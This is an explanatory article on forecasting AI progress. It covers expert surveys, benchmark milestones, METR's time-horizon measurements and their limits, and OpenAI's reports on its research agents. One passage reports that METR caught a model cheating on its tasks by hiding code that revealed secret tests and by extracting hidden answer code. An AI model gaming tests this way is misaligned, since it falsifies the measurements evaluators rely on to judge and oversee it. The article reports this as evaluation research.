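The questions asked before the main one may explain more of the difference. People who get the version about occupations first estimate dates for particular jobs, such as surgeon and AI researcher, and name one that they think machines will take over last, so they have a very hard job in mind when they reach the main question. People who get the version about tasks have nothing so specific to think about. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts' researchers say it is unclear why the gap is so large, but they think the different definitions and wording may be part of the reason. AI Impacts assigns the two versions at random, so the answers half a century apart came from two similar groups of experts, and no individual contradicted himself.

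A smaller change in wording also affects the forecasts. Some respondents estimate the probability that the machines will exist by a given year, and others name the year by which that probability will reach a given level. Sarma and colleagues report that such differences can move the forecast date by 10 to 15 years, about as much as ChatGPT and GPT-4 seem to have moved it.

Comparing answers to the same question over time is therefore safer than relying on any single date. Since 2022 the date for tasks has moved 17 years earlier and the date for occupations 66 years earlier. From 2016 to 2022 the two dates moved in opposite directions, with the date for occupations moving more than twenty years later.

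### Milestones that can be checked

The surveys also ask about narrower achievements, and events have caught up with several of them.

| Milestone | Survey | 50% date | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding laundry as fast as a shop employee | 2016 | about 2022 | The fastest research robot of 2022 folded 30 to 40 garments an hour |
| Writing a high-school essay that would get a high grade | 2016 | 2026 | Chatbots could do this by 2023 |
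| Matching the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2016 | about 2050 | DeepSeek reported 118 points out of 120 in November 2025 |
| Solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2024 | about 2054 | OpenAI claimed to have done so in September 2026 |

Researchers were too optimistic about laundry and too pessimistic about the other three milestones, especially mathematics. This fits the pattern for drivers and benchmarks, where physical work took longer than expected and written work with checkable answers took less time. However, four milestones are a small selection, and DeepSeek tested its own model on an exam from the year before.

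In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the respondents surveyed in 2023 gave AI at least a 50% chance of achieving three other things by 2028: building from scratch a website that processes payments, downloading and fine-tuning a language model without help, and writing a song that nobody could tell from a popular musician's new one. That date is still more than a year away, and AI looks likely to achieve the first two in time, since models now succeed at much harder programming tasks. The song is more difficult to judge because the answer depends on the listener.

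The forecast of 2054 needs more care because it is still disputed whether the event has happened. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven Millennium Prize problems and offered a million dollars for each. One is to determine whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, always have smooth solutions in three dimensions. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that AI had solved it. On 24 October, Todd (2026) wrote in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI "seems to have" solved the problem, but that the result was not yet formally validated and validation could take several years. The Clay institute's rules require publication in a recognised outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians, so OpenAI could not win the prize before late 2028.

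The survey asked about problems "like" the Millennium ones, so a different long-standing problem might also count. Todd writes that AI had solved hundreds more important open problems by October. The article he links to in *The Economist* attributes this claim to OpenAI, which has warned that results without a computer-checked proof could contain errors. If even one major result is correct, AI will have done in less than two years what the median researcher expected to take about thirty.

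### Who is on the panel

LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts, of whom 63 were computer scientists, 57 worked in industry, 60 were economists and 97 were on the research staff of policy think tanks. The same questions were also answered by 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public between mid-August and mid-September 2025. More than half of the experts were economists or policy researchers, which makes the median expert forecast less useful on what models can do but more useful on their effects.

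In the panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), published that November, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. AI Impacts' respondents had forecast a much later date, 2054, but the panel's question was easier, since helping would be enough, and its members answered a month or two after the olympiad result. The panel's members also disagreed widely: the most optimistic quarter gave at least 81% and the most pessimistic quarter 30% or less, according to figures in Wladawsky-Berger (2025). When they forecast what share of the sales of newly approved drugs in 2040 would come from drugs that AI had discovered, the top quarter of forecasts were at least 50% and the bottom quarter 10% or less.

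Most experts expected slower progress than the heads of the AI companies, who were predicting human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. The public expected even slower progress and gave lower forecasts than the experts on 71% of questions. For example, the median expert thought that generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, while the median member of the public thought 10%.

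The wording of a question also led to an error in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. It first stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks. But the panel had been asked what percentage of its own members would choose "rapid" as the best description at the end of 2030. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects a quarter of the panel to choose "rapid", should answer 25%. Nobody can therefore convert the 23% into a probability of rapid progress without knowing how each expert reasoned. Readers pointed out the error, and the Institute corrected the text.

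### Forecasts that events overtook

Several of LEAP's forecasts looked too low within months.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on hard LiveCodeBench Pro problems | Experts: 14% in 2026, 33% in 2030 | At least 33% in December 2025 |
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | Experts: 3.4 hours; superforecasters: 3.5 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
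| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |

The panel also greatly underestimated progress on FrontierMath, the set of extremely hard mathematics problems. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and forecast a best score of 32% for the end of 2026, which was higher than most members expected, and 97% for 2030. The best score reached 40% a year early and 94% in September 2026.

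The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* dates the panel's forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming contest problems, to November and December 2025. Within weeks of the survey closing, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, above the median expert's forecast of 14% for 2030. However, a reader of the post worked out that the hard set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. The forecast of 14% therefore meant about two problems. When the panel answered, each of the four best models had solved one problem, though not all the same one, and together they had solved three. A model that can solve a third of such problems in general would often score 12 points higher or lower on a set of 15 by chance.

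Todd gives a different result for the same benchmark, 53% by the end of 2025, and doesn't explain where it comes from. The paper that introduced the benchmark, *LiveCodeBench Pro*, found that the best model of mid-2025 solved 53% of the medium problems and none of the hard ones, so Todd may have used the medium figure by mistake. Or a later model may have solved eight of the 15 hard problems, which would also be 53%. The Forecasting Research Institute says only that the question will resolve at 33% or higher, which is consistent with the second explanation. Of the two figures, only 33% comes from a known model and a known set of problems. On either figure, Todd's own forecast of 23% for the end of 2026 was too low, and the median expert's was even lower.

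The panel forecast the 80% time horizon in a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The record was an hour and a half until 8 May, when METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at just over three hours. Members had expected such a result around the end of the year, but it came while the survey was still open. The median expert forecast that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours in 2030, which is less than one and a half doublings from the Mythos result.

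### How the panel changed its mind

LEAP can track how individuals' views change, which AI Impacts' surveys can't, because many of the same people answer again. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, members rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised for technologies. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the ratings of 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters, who were more sceptical, moved further, so the gap between the two groups halved in nine months.

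These changes reflect participants revising their answers, not a new sample. They are modest, considering how many of the panel's shorter-term forecasts had turned out too low. About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one. Members might reasonably have thought that a better score in programming contests is weak evidence of whether AI will matter as much as agriculture.

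The same survey covered artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common name for AI that can do more or less everything people can do with their minds. LEAP defines it as a system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical, on at least 90% of the useful mental work, and costs no more than five times as much as they do. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panel members would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

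The date of 2050, often reported as when experts think AGI is as likely as not, applies only if AGI arrives this century. Given an 80% chance of that, the overall chance of AGI is 40% by 2050 (half of 80%) and 60% by 2065 (three quarters of 80%), and it would pass 50% around 2057. This calculation is rough because the medians for the two questions may come from different people.

LEAP's date is eight years later than AI Impacts' 2042, or about fifteen years later by the calculation above, although one would expect it to be earlier. LEAP asks only about mental work and allows the machine to cost more than a person, while AI Impacts' respondents had to imagine machines that do everything more cheaply than people, including physical work such as plumbing. The LEAP panel also answered sixteen months later, after a period of fast progress. Who answers and how the question is worded seem to affect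 these dates more than those sixteen months of progress.

In the next round, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, members made forecasts about catastrophes, losses from cybercrime and when a major government would restrict the release of a model.

### Who forecast best?

In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared different groups' forecasts of AI progress over the previous 18 months. He concluded that almost everyone had underestimated it. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, and AI experts did better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. When they promised something within six months, he writes, someone who expected it within six to 18 months would have "done pretty well".

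Todd is not a neutral judge. He was a member of the panel, and a finding that sceptics were wrong supports his March 2025 argument that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. However, he scores his own forecasts publicly and finds that he, too, mostly erred by underestimating progress. Three of his five LEAP forecasts fell within his intervals, and the other two were much too low. In early 2025 he did not know whether the previous year's faster trend would last, so he often picked a number halfway between it and the older, slower trend, but the faster trend continued.

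There is good evidence that experts have underestimated the pace of AI progress, at least on benchmarks and revenue, but not every group of forecasters has. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes the respondents to AI Digest's survey for 2025, an optimistic group, as about right on benchmarks.

Superforecasters' low rank fits the forecasts of 2025 better than those of 2026. By this spring they expected AGI and an eight-hour time horizon sooner than experts did. They also expected faster progress on ForecastBench, a test of how accurately AI systems forecast. The median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' own score by 2028, against 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* warns against reading this as enthusiasm. Many of the superforecasters thought the test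 made AI look better than it is, because it includes many questions on weather, sport and markets. Several AI systems also take the test every two weeks, and one could pass by luck. If each of 20 attempts had a 5% chance of a lucky pass, there would be a 64% chance of at least one. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has a reason to play down their rivals, but the objection is sound.

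Todd's verdict on company leaders is the weakest part of his comparison. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website, had settled five prominent predictions by September and counted only the olympiad gold medal as correct. Of the four failures, one was Hinton's prediction about radiologists and three came from company heads. Amodei had predicted that AI would write 90% of code, Musk that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman that agents would join the workforce that year. Five predictions is a tiny sample, and the site picks the most prominent claims, which are more likely to fail. Todd and the site also disagree partly because they grade late arrivals differently. If a leader promises something in six months and it arrives after 18, the site records a failure and Todd records a small delay, although it took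 three times as long as promised.

The ranking also depends on the period, because when progress is fast the most optimistic group will come out ahead whether or not it has any special insight. Company leaders were also the optimists about driverless cars, and a comparison made in 2021 would have ranked them last.

Most of Todd's questions concern tests rather than the wider economy, where the cautious forecasters were right. Most of them, including Todd, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and he agrees that there has been none, even though AI revenue and the share of work done with AI's help both exceeded the forecasts. The cautious forecasters deserve only moderate credit, since national output rarely changes much in 18 months. Experts expect larger effects later. *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (Chivers, 2026) describes a survey in which economists,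 technology workers and forecasters thought that the fastest progress by 2030 could raise growth to rates last seen around the Second World War and push people out of the labour force.

### No AGI forecast has been settled

Nobody has yet been able to judge a forecast of the date of AGI right or wrong under agreed rules. Sarma and colleagues call this one of the field's main weaknesses, because calibration can't be measured without settled forecasts. They find it somewhat reassuring that surveys, prediction markets and projections based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. That reassurance is limited because the people behind all three follow the same model releases and read one another's work.

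In the first nine days of October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 people who had published research on AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports the results. The poll gave everyone the same definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Of the respondents, 22% said that AGI already exists and 24% expected it within two years. More than half thought that it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The poll is too small to show how common each view is, but it shows that researchers can disagree about whether AGI already exists even when they use the same definition and look at the same systems.

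LEAP deals with this by letting its members vote. That gives its forecasters something definite to predict, but the result depends on who is on the panel at the time. A vote in 2035 that AGI exists would settle LEAP's question but not AI Impacts', because a machine could pass LEAP's test without being able to do a physical task such as folding a shirt.

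## Extrapolating the length of tasks that AI can complete

Forecasters who distrust expert opinion can instead take something that has grown steadily and extrapolate the trend to estimate when it will reach the level they care about. The best-known forecast of this kind in AI extends the trend in models' time horizons, the length of tasks they can complete. METR published its graph of time horizons in March 2025. A Google DeepMind engineer quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes it as "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal". The AI Futures Project, whose scenario AI 2027 relies on the same trend, called it the best benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI.

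### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes people to complete. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, it assembled 170 tasks, nearly all in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes three seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another takes about an hour, and speeding up a tool for testing share trades by a factor of 30 takes eight hours. METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and asked them to work as fast as they could. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. METR had no usable timings for 21 tasks and estimated their length.

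Each model then attempts every task about eight times (six in METR's later work), using tools such as a code editor. A program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Where a task has a graded score, success means reaching a level that represents human performance. For each model, METR fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and h and β are numbers that METR fits to the model's results. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes through 80%. The formula resembles the one behind the ECI, but uses human working time in place of a difficulty inferred from models' scores.

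A model's time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long the model works alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents usually finish several times faster than people. A model's chance of success at its horizon is even on average, but it varies from task to task. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR also requires a task to be a single piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand copies of the model could solve one each.

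### From 50% to 99% reliability

On the original set of tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of METR's researchers, rounds this to 4 hours 50 minutes. The model's 80% horizon was only 27 minutes. These two figures are enough to work out the slope of the curve. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and 4 hours 49 minutes is 289 minutes, so:

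β = ln 4 / ln(289/27) = 1.386 / 2.371 ≈ 0.585

Halving the task's length multiplies the odds of success by 2^0.585, or about 1.5. Going from even odds to 99 to 1 therefore requires more than eleven halvings.

| Success rate | Task length on Opus 4.5's curve |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | about 7 minutes |
| 95% | about 2 minutes |
| 99% | about 7 seconds |

The figure for 99% is too uncertain to take literally. Ord's assumption of a constant failure rate gives about four minutes, but it also puts the 80% horizon at 93 minutes, more than three times what METR found. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks would distort the result. But both calculations imply that a model with a horizon of nearly five hours is highly reliable only on tasks that take a few minutes at most.

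METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow about as fast as those at lower reliability. If all of them double every four months, the 99% horizon would reach 4 hours 49 minutes about two years after the 50% horizon does on Ord's assumption, and nearly four years after on METR's curve. An employer who needs 99% reliability could therefore have to wait years after AI looks ready by the 50% measure.

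The choice of success rate can also change which model ranks first. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released a few days before Opus 4.5, had a much shorter 50% horizon but a slightly longer 80% horizon (32 minutes).

### The 2025 forecast and what followed

The longest 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in April 2025. METR found that the horizon had doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240 days. It extended this trend to 167 hours, a month of full-time work, which it chose partly because new employees start to be useful after about a month. Its central estimate for reaching that length was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. METR added that progress since 2024 looked faster, and that if this pace continued, AI could reach a one-month horizon in 2027 or even late 2026.

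These dates are easy to reproduce. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about one hour in February 2025, and going from one hour to 167 hours takes log₂ 167, or about 7.4, doublings. That is 52 months if each doubling takes seven months, or 30 months if each takes four.

| Doubling time | Horizon in February 2026 | One working month reached |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 hours | mid-2029 |
| 131 days | 6.9 hours | October 2027 |
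| 4 months | 8 hours | August 2027 |
| 89 days | 17 hours | December 2026 |

The doubling time affects the extrapolated date far more than the starting point does. In March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated recent horizons by up to a quarter. With a doubling time of four months, the correction moves the date by less than six weeks.

The two shorter figures in days come from January 2026, when METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models. Most of the new estimates fell within the old intervals, but together they showed a steeper trend, with horizons doubling every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates of the doubling time were slightly longer than the shortest of these. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), estimated that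 METR's 80% horizons doubled every 4.2 months, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gave a doubling time of roughly four months.

Within a year, progress had outpaced METR's main forecast, which had the horizon doubling every seven months. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The seven-month trend implied 3.3 hours, which is below that interval. METR had also mentioned a faster trend, based on the 143-day doubling time of models released in 2024. That trend implied about six hours, which is just inside the interval.

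Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made the same kind of error over a much shorter period. On 14 January 2026 she forecast a record time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40. She had started from about five hours for Opus 4.5 and allowed for growth somewhat faster than the long-run trend. Seven weeks later, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecasts for software already felt much too conservative. Even if the horizon doubled only every seven months after Opus 4.6, it would grow from 12 hours to about 35 by the end of December.

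Some of the earlier growth in time horizons may have required less improvement in AI than it seems. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-analysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The record passed through most of this easy stretch between GPT-4 in March 2023 and the end of 2024, which makes trends that start in 2023 look steeper. The easy stretch can't explain the growth from one hour to 12, all of which came later.

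### Why the measure reached its ceiling

METR can estimate a model's 50% horizon only if the model fails at enough tasks. By 2026 the best models completed most of the tasks, so the estimate depended heavily on a few very long ones. The new set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, and Cotra notes that METR more often had to guess how long people take to complete these.

Suppose a model completes 10 of 20 tasks that each take a person about 16 hours. Its success rate is 50%, with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/20), or 11 percentage points. On a curve as flat as Opus 4.5's, 11 points correspond to roughly one doubling of task length. Even if METR had timed the tasks perfectly, the 95% interval for the horizon would run from about a quarter of the estimate to more than four times the estimate.

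When METR added the Mythos preview to its graph in May 2026, it put the model's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Anyone extending the trend now has to leave out the most capable models, which matter most for the forecast. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of AI's effects on the software business, follows METR's warning and excludes every model above 16 hours. It must then extend the trend by another 3.4 doublings to reach tasks that take a working month. It describes the resulting dates as an extrapolation, and its error bands account for the choice of models but not for how few long tasks METR has.

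Cheating makes the results even less certain. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR found that the model's horizon depended heavily on whether such runs were counted as failures, counted as successes or left out, and on how many cheating attempts it detected. The instructions given to a model can also affect how often it cheats.

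Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but timing people on them takes many hours of work. If three people each spend a working month on the same task, that takes 501 hours. Five such tasks would take about as long as all the human attempts in the original study, which totalled 2,529 hours. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it used five separate tasks. One was a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model quickly, and another tested the model's judgement of conceptual arguments.

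METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks it estimated would take people far longer than those in the old set. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that calls for judgement than at coding. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

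Progress therefore seems to have continued past the old ceiling, at least on work that a computer can check. But the new measurements are less exact because they rely on estimated task lengths. If METR estimates that a task takes a person 200 hours and it really takes 100, the horizon would be too long. The result on test design is also hard to interpret without knowing how often METR's staff find a human colleague's design useful.

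### The S-curve alternative

An exponential trend can be the early part of an S-curve that later levels off. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that METR's data supported an S-curve at least as well as an exponential. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, fell on 6 June 2025. The curve's mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential.

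Much of that difference comes from how each side measured error. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, so being wrong by a factor of two counts the same for every model. Ge and colleagues fitted the horizon itself, which gives the newest models almost all the weight. A curve that overestimates GPT-2's two-second horizon a hundredfold is off by little more than three minutes, while one that misses a 160-minute horizon by a tenth is off by 16 minutes. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair, and that they tested their curves on the same data they used to fit them.

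An S-curve of this shape levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. The record in June 2025 was a little under two hours, so the ceiling should be below four hours. METR had already measured Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes in December, although the lower end of its confidence interval was 1 hour 49 minutes. Opus 4.6, which METR added to the graph eleven days after the date on the paper, was harder to reconcile with the curve because the lower end of its interval was 5.3 hours, even after the March correction.

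Ge and colleagues also proposed a model that multiplies two S-curves, one for a language model's basic ability and one for its skill at reasoning. They dated the first inflection point to November 2024 and the second to June 2026. Their projection stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. The seven-month trend gives a horizon of five or six hours in July, so both projections were already too low by May, when Mythos had reached at least 16 hours.

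The reasoning behind the two-part model is more persuasive than its dates. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points keeps growing quickly until the last one flattens, because each new technique takes over as gains from the previous one run out. On this view, extending the exponential assumes that developers will keep finding techniques as productive as reasoning was. METR replies that a levelling-off curve fits poorly because the data show no slowdown, and that tiny changes in the data can give it very different ceilings. That sensitivity is a good reason to distrust any particular ceiling, but it also means that the data can't rule out a ceiling.

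### How much evidence supports the trend

Most public forecasts of AI agents' progress depend heavily on METR. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, tried to forecast AI milestones but concluded that the public evidence was too thin. His audit, a single-author preprint, covers 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026. Of the 71 measurements he classed as substantive, 52 (73%) came from METR's January set of tasks. Because these measurements share tasks and methods, they can share the same errors, which makes them much weaker evidence than 52 independent studies. METR says that if its tasks happen to be too easy for AI, its graph will show too long a horizon for every model, but the slope may still be right.

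Costa chose his systems for a study that needed METR's horizons, so the 73% describes his sample, not the whole field. He found seven systems with both a known horizon and a public estimate of the computing power used in training. That is too few to say with much confidence how far a given increase in computing power lengthens the horizon. The gap is partly due to his choice of data. None of the 35 openly available models in his sample has a horizon on the new tasks, but METR had measured several such models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 Thinking, on the old ones.

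Costa also compared METR's two sets of tasks. Across seven models measured on both, one doubling on the old set corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39). Some of the apparent acceleration in January 2026 may therefore have come from the change of tasks. If the ratio is right, doubling times of 131 and 89 days on the new tasks would have been about 158 and 107 days on the old ones. Both are still much shorter than the original 207 days, so the change of tasks would explain only a minor part of the difference. Seven models are too few to determine the ratio precisely, and Costa estimates that it would take about 31 to detect a 10% difference reliably.

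### Tidy tasks and ordinary work

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and everything a person needs to do them, and a program can mark the result. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's announcement of the original study, warned that the models of the time couldn't reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as a remote executive assistant's. It also said it was unclear how longer horizons were connected to real-world effects.

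The people METR timed were also new to each task, and someone who knows a project works much faster. In a METR experiment, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix real problems in METR's own software as the staff who maintained it. The models' success rate matched what would be predicted from the contractors' times rather than the maintainers'. By that ratio, a 16-hour horizon corresponds to about one to three hours of work by an experienced colleague. The experiment was small, and the ratio could be quite different at another company.

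The time a task takes a human is an imperfect guide to its difficulty for AI, because AI's abilities are uneven. Ord points out that AI quickly finishes some work that would take a person an extremely long time. METR expects time horizons for different kinds of valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude, though it found similar exponential growth in other fields.

To test whether messiness slows progress, METR rated its longer tasks on 16 features of real work, such as limited resources or changing conditions. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but they improved at about the same pace on both. If that holds for ordinary jobs, messiness only delays AI by a fixed number of doublings in task length. However, even METR's messiest tasks were scored automatically, and METR later found that agents' results look substantially worse when someone judges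 the whole piece of work.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), the technology writer Naam argued that the untidiness of real work also slows the growth of AI's task horizons. He compared extensions of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, and concluded that real horizons are far shorter and that the gap is widening. His evidence that it is widening includes OpenAI's 80% horizon from June to October, a short period for judging a trend. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) supports his claim that real horizons are shorter. It reported that the company's agents completed only 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, though this was twice the share in March.

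## AI agents doing research inside the laboratories

AI companies are a good place to check whether progress on benchmarks carries over to real work. Their researchers get new models first, use them heavily, and spend much of their time on software, which models handle well. Since September 2026, OpenAI has published how often its agents succeed at work that its researchers give them. Google DeepMind has released a similar chart, and Anthropic has let METR examine its internal records. The results also matter for forecasts, because AI that speeds up AI research could make all later progress faster, a process known as recursive self-improvement.

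### OpenAI's two reports

OpenAI published its first report on 6 September, with results from January to July. It grouped the tasks that researchers had given to coding agents by how long a person would probably take to do them. An AI agent then classified each task as a success or a failure, and the report left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Success rates had generally risen, but in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group, a person had stepped in at least once.

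The update that OpenAI published on 18 November gives success rates for agents working on their own.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These figures describe real work, unlike METR's time horizons, but they are less exact. The tasks differ from month to month, and OpenAI estimated their length instead of timing people. Leaving out uncertain outcomes could also change the success rate considerably. If a quarter of all tasks were uncertain and 46% of the rest succeeded, the overall success rate could be anywhere from 35% to 60%.

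Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. The table's figures for technical questions and training environments come from the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Training environments are the simulated settings in which developers train and test models.

| Kind of work | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
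| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building training and evaluation environments | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

According to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, OpenAI also gave rates for broader categories: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Agents do better at monitoring, explaining and summarising than at building things other software will depend on. This is a little surprising, since these agents are meant for coding. One likely reason is that a summary can still be useful with small errors, unlike code that serves millions of users.

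The reports also show how hard it is to score a company's forecasts about itself. In autumn 2025 OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and in the September report it declared the goal met. OpenAI defines this as a system that does clearly specified research work under human direction, including work that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition does not include a success rate. In October the agents completed only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help, so they presumably fail at most tasks that take days. OpenAI may have met its goal as worded, but outsiders learn little from that. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which outsiders will also be unable to judge unless OpenAI specifies how often the system must succeed.

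### Changes in what researchers delegate

OpenAI warned that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports. This effect could be large. Suppose researchers gave agents only two kinds of work, monitoring (79% success) and code for running models (25%). Increasing monitoring's share of the tasks from 30% to 70% would raise the overall success rate from 41% to 63% without any improvement in the models.

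A change in the mix of tasks may have raised agents' success rate. In its September report, OpenAI found that agents' work had grown in every category since January, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring runs, the two kinds of work at which agents later scored highest. Monitoring a training run can take a person several hours without being difficult, so more of this work could raise the success rate even among long tasks.

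Other changes would have had the opposite effect. Researchers tend to hand over harder work as they come to trust the agents, and OpenAI found that they were delegating longer and more high-level tasks. Sorting tasks by length corrects for only part of this, because a three-hour task in October may be harder than a three-hour task in March. OpenAI could separate the two effects by giving its current agents the tasks from March, using those tasks as a kind of benchmark.

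Delegation alone still can't easily explain a doubling of the success rate in seven months. Researchers also considered agents' costs and benefits far more closely than a survey respondent would, because they used agents all day. At list prices, the median researcher's use would have cost more than $600 a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October. The company doesn't pay its own list prices, but it could have used the computing power for something else.

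### Minutes at work, hours on benchmarks

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* puts the 80% time horizon for real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. The Google figure, from a chart Google DeepMind published with its Gemini Argon model, covers a single period, so it can't show whether the horizon is growing.

To compare these figures with benchmarks, Naam uses a rule of thumb that METR's 80% horizon doubles with about every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). This gives a horizon of nearly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times longer than its real one, and about six hours for Google, 41 times longer than its real one. Both horizons are estimates based on models that METR tested earlier, not measurements.

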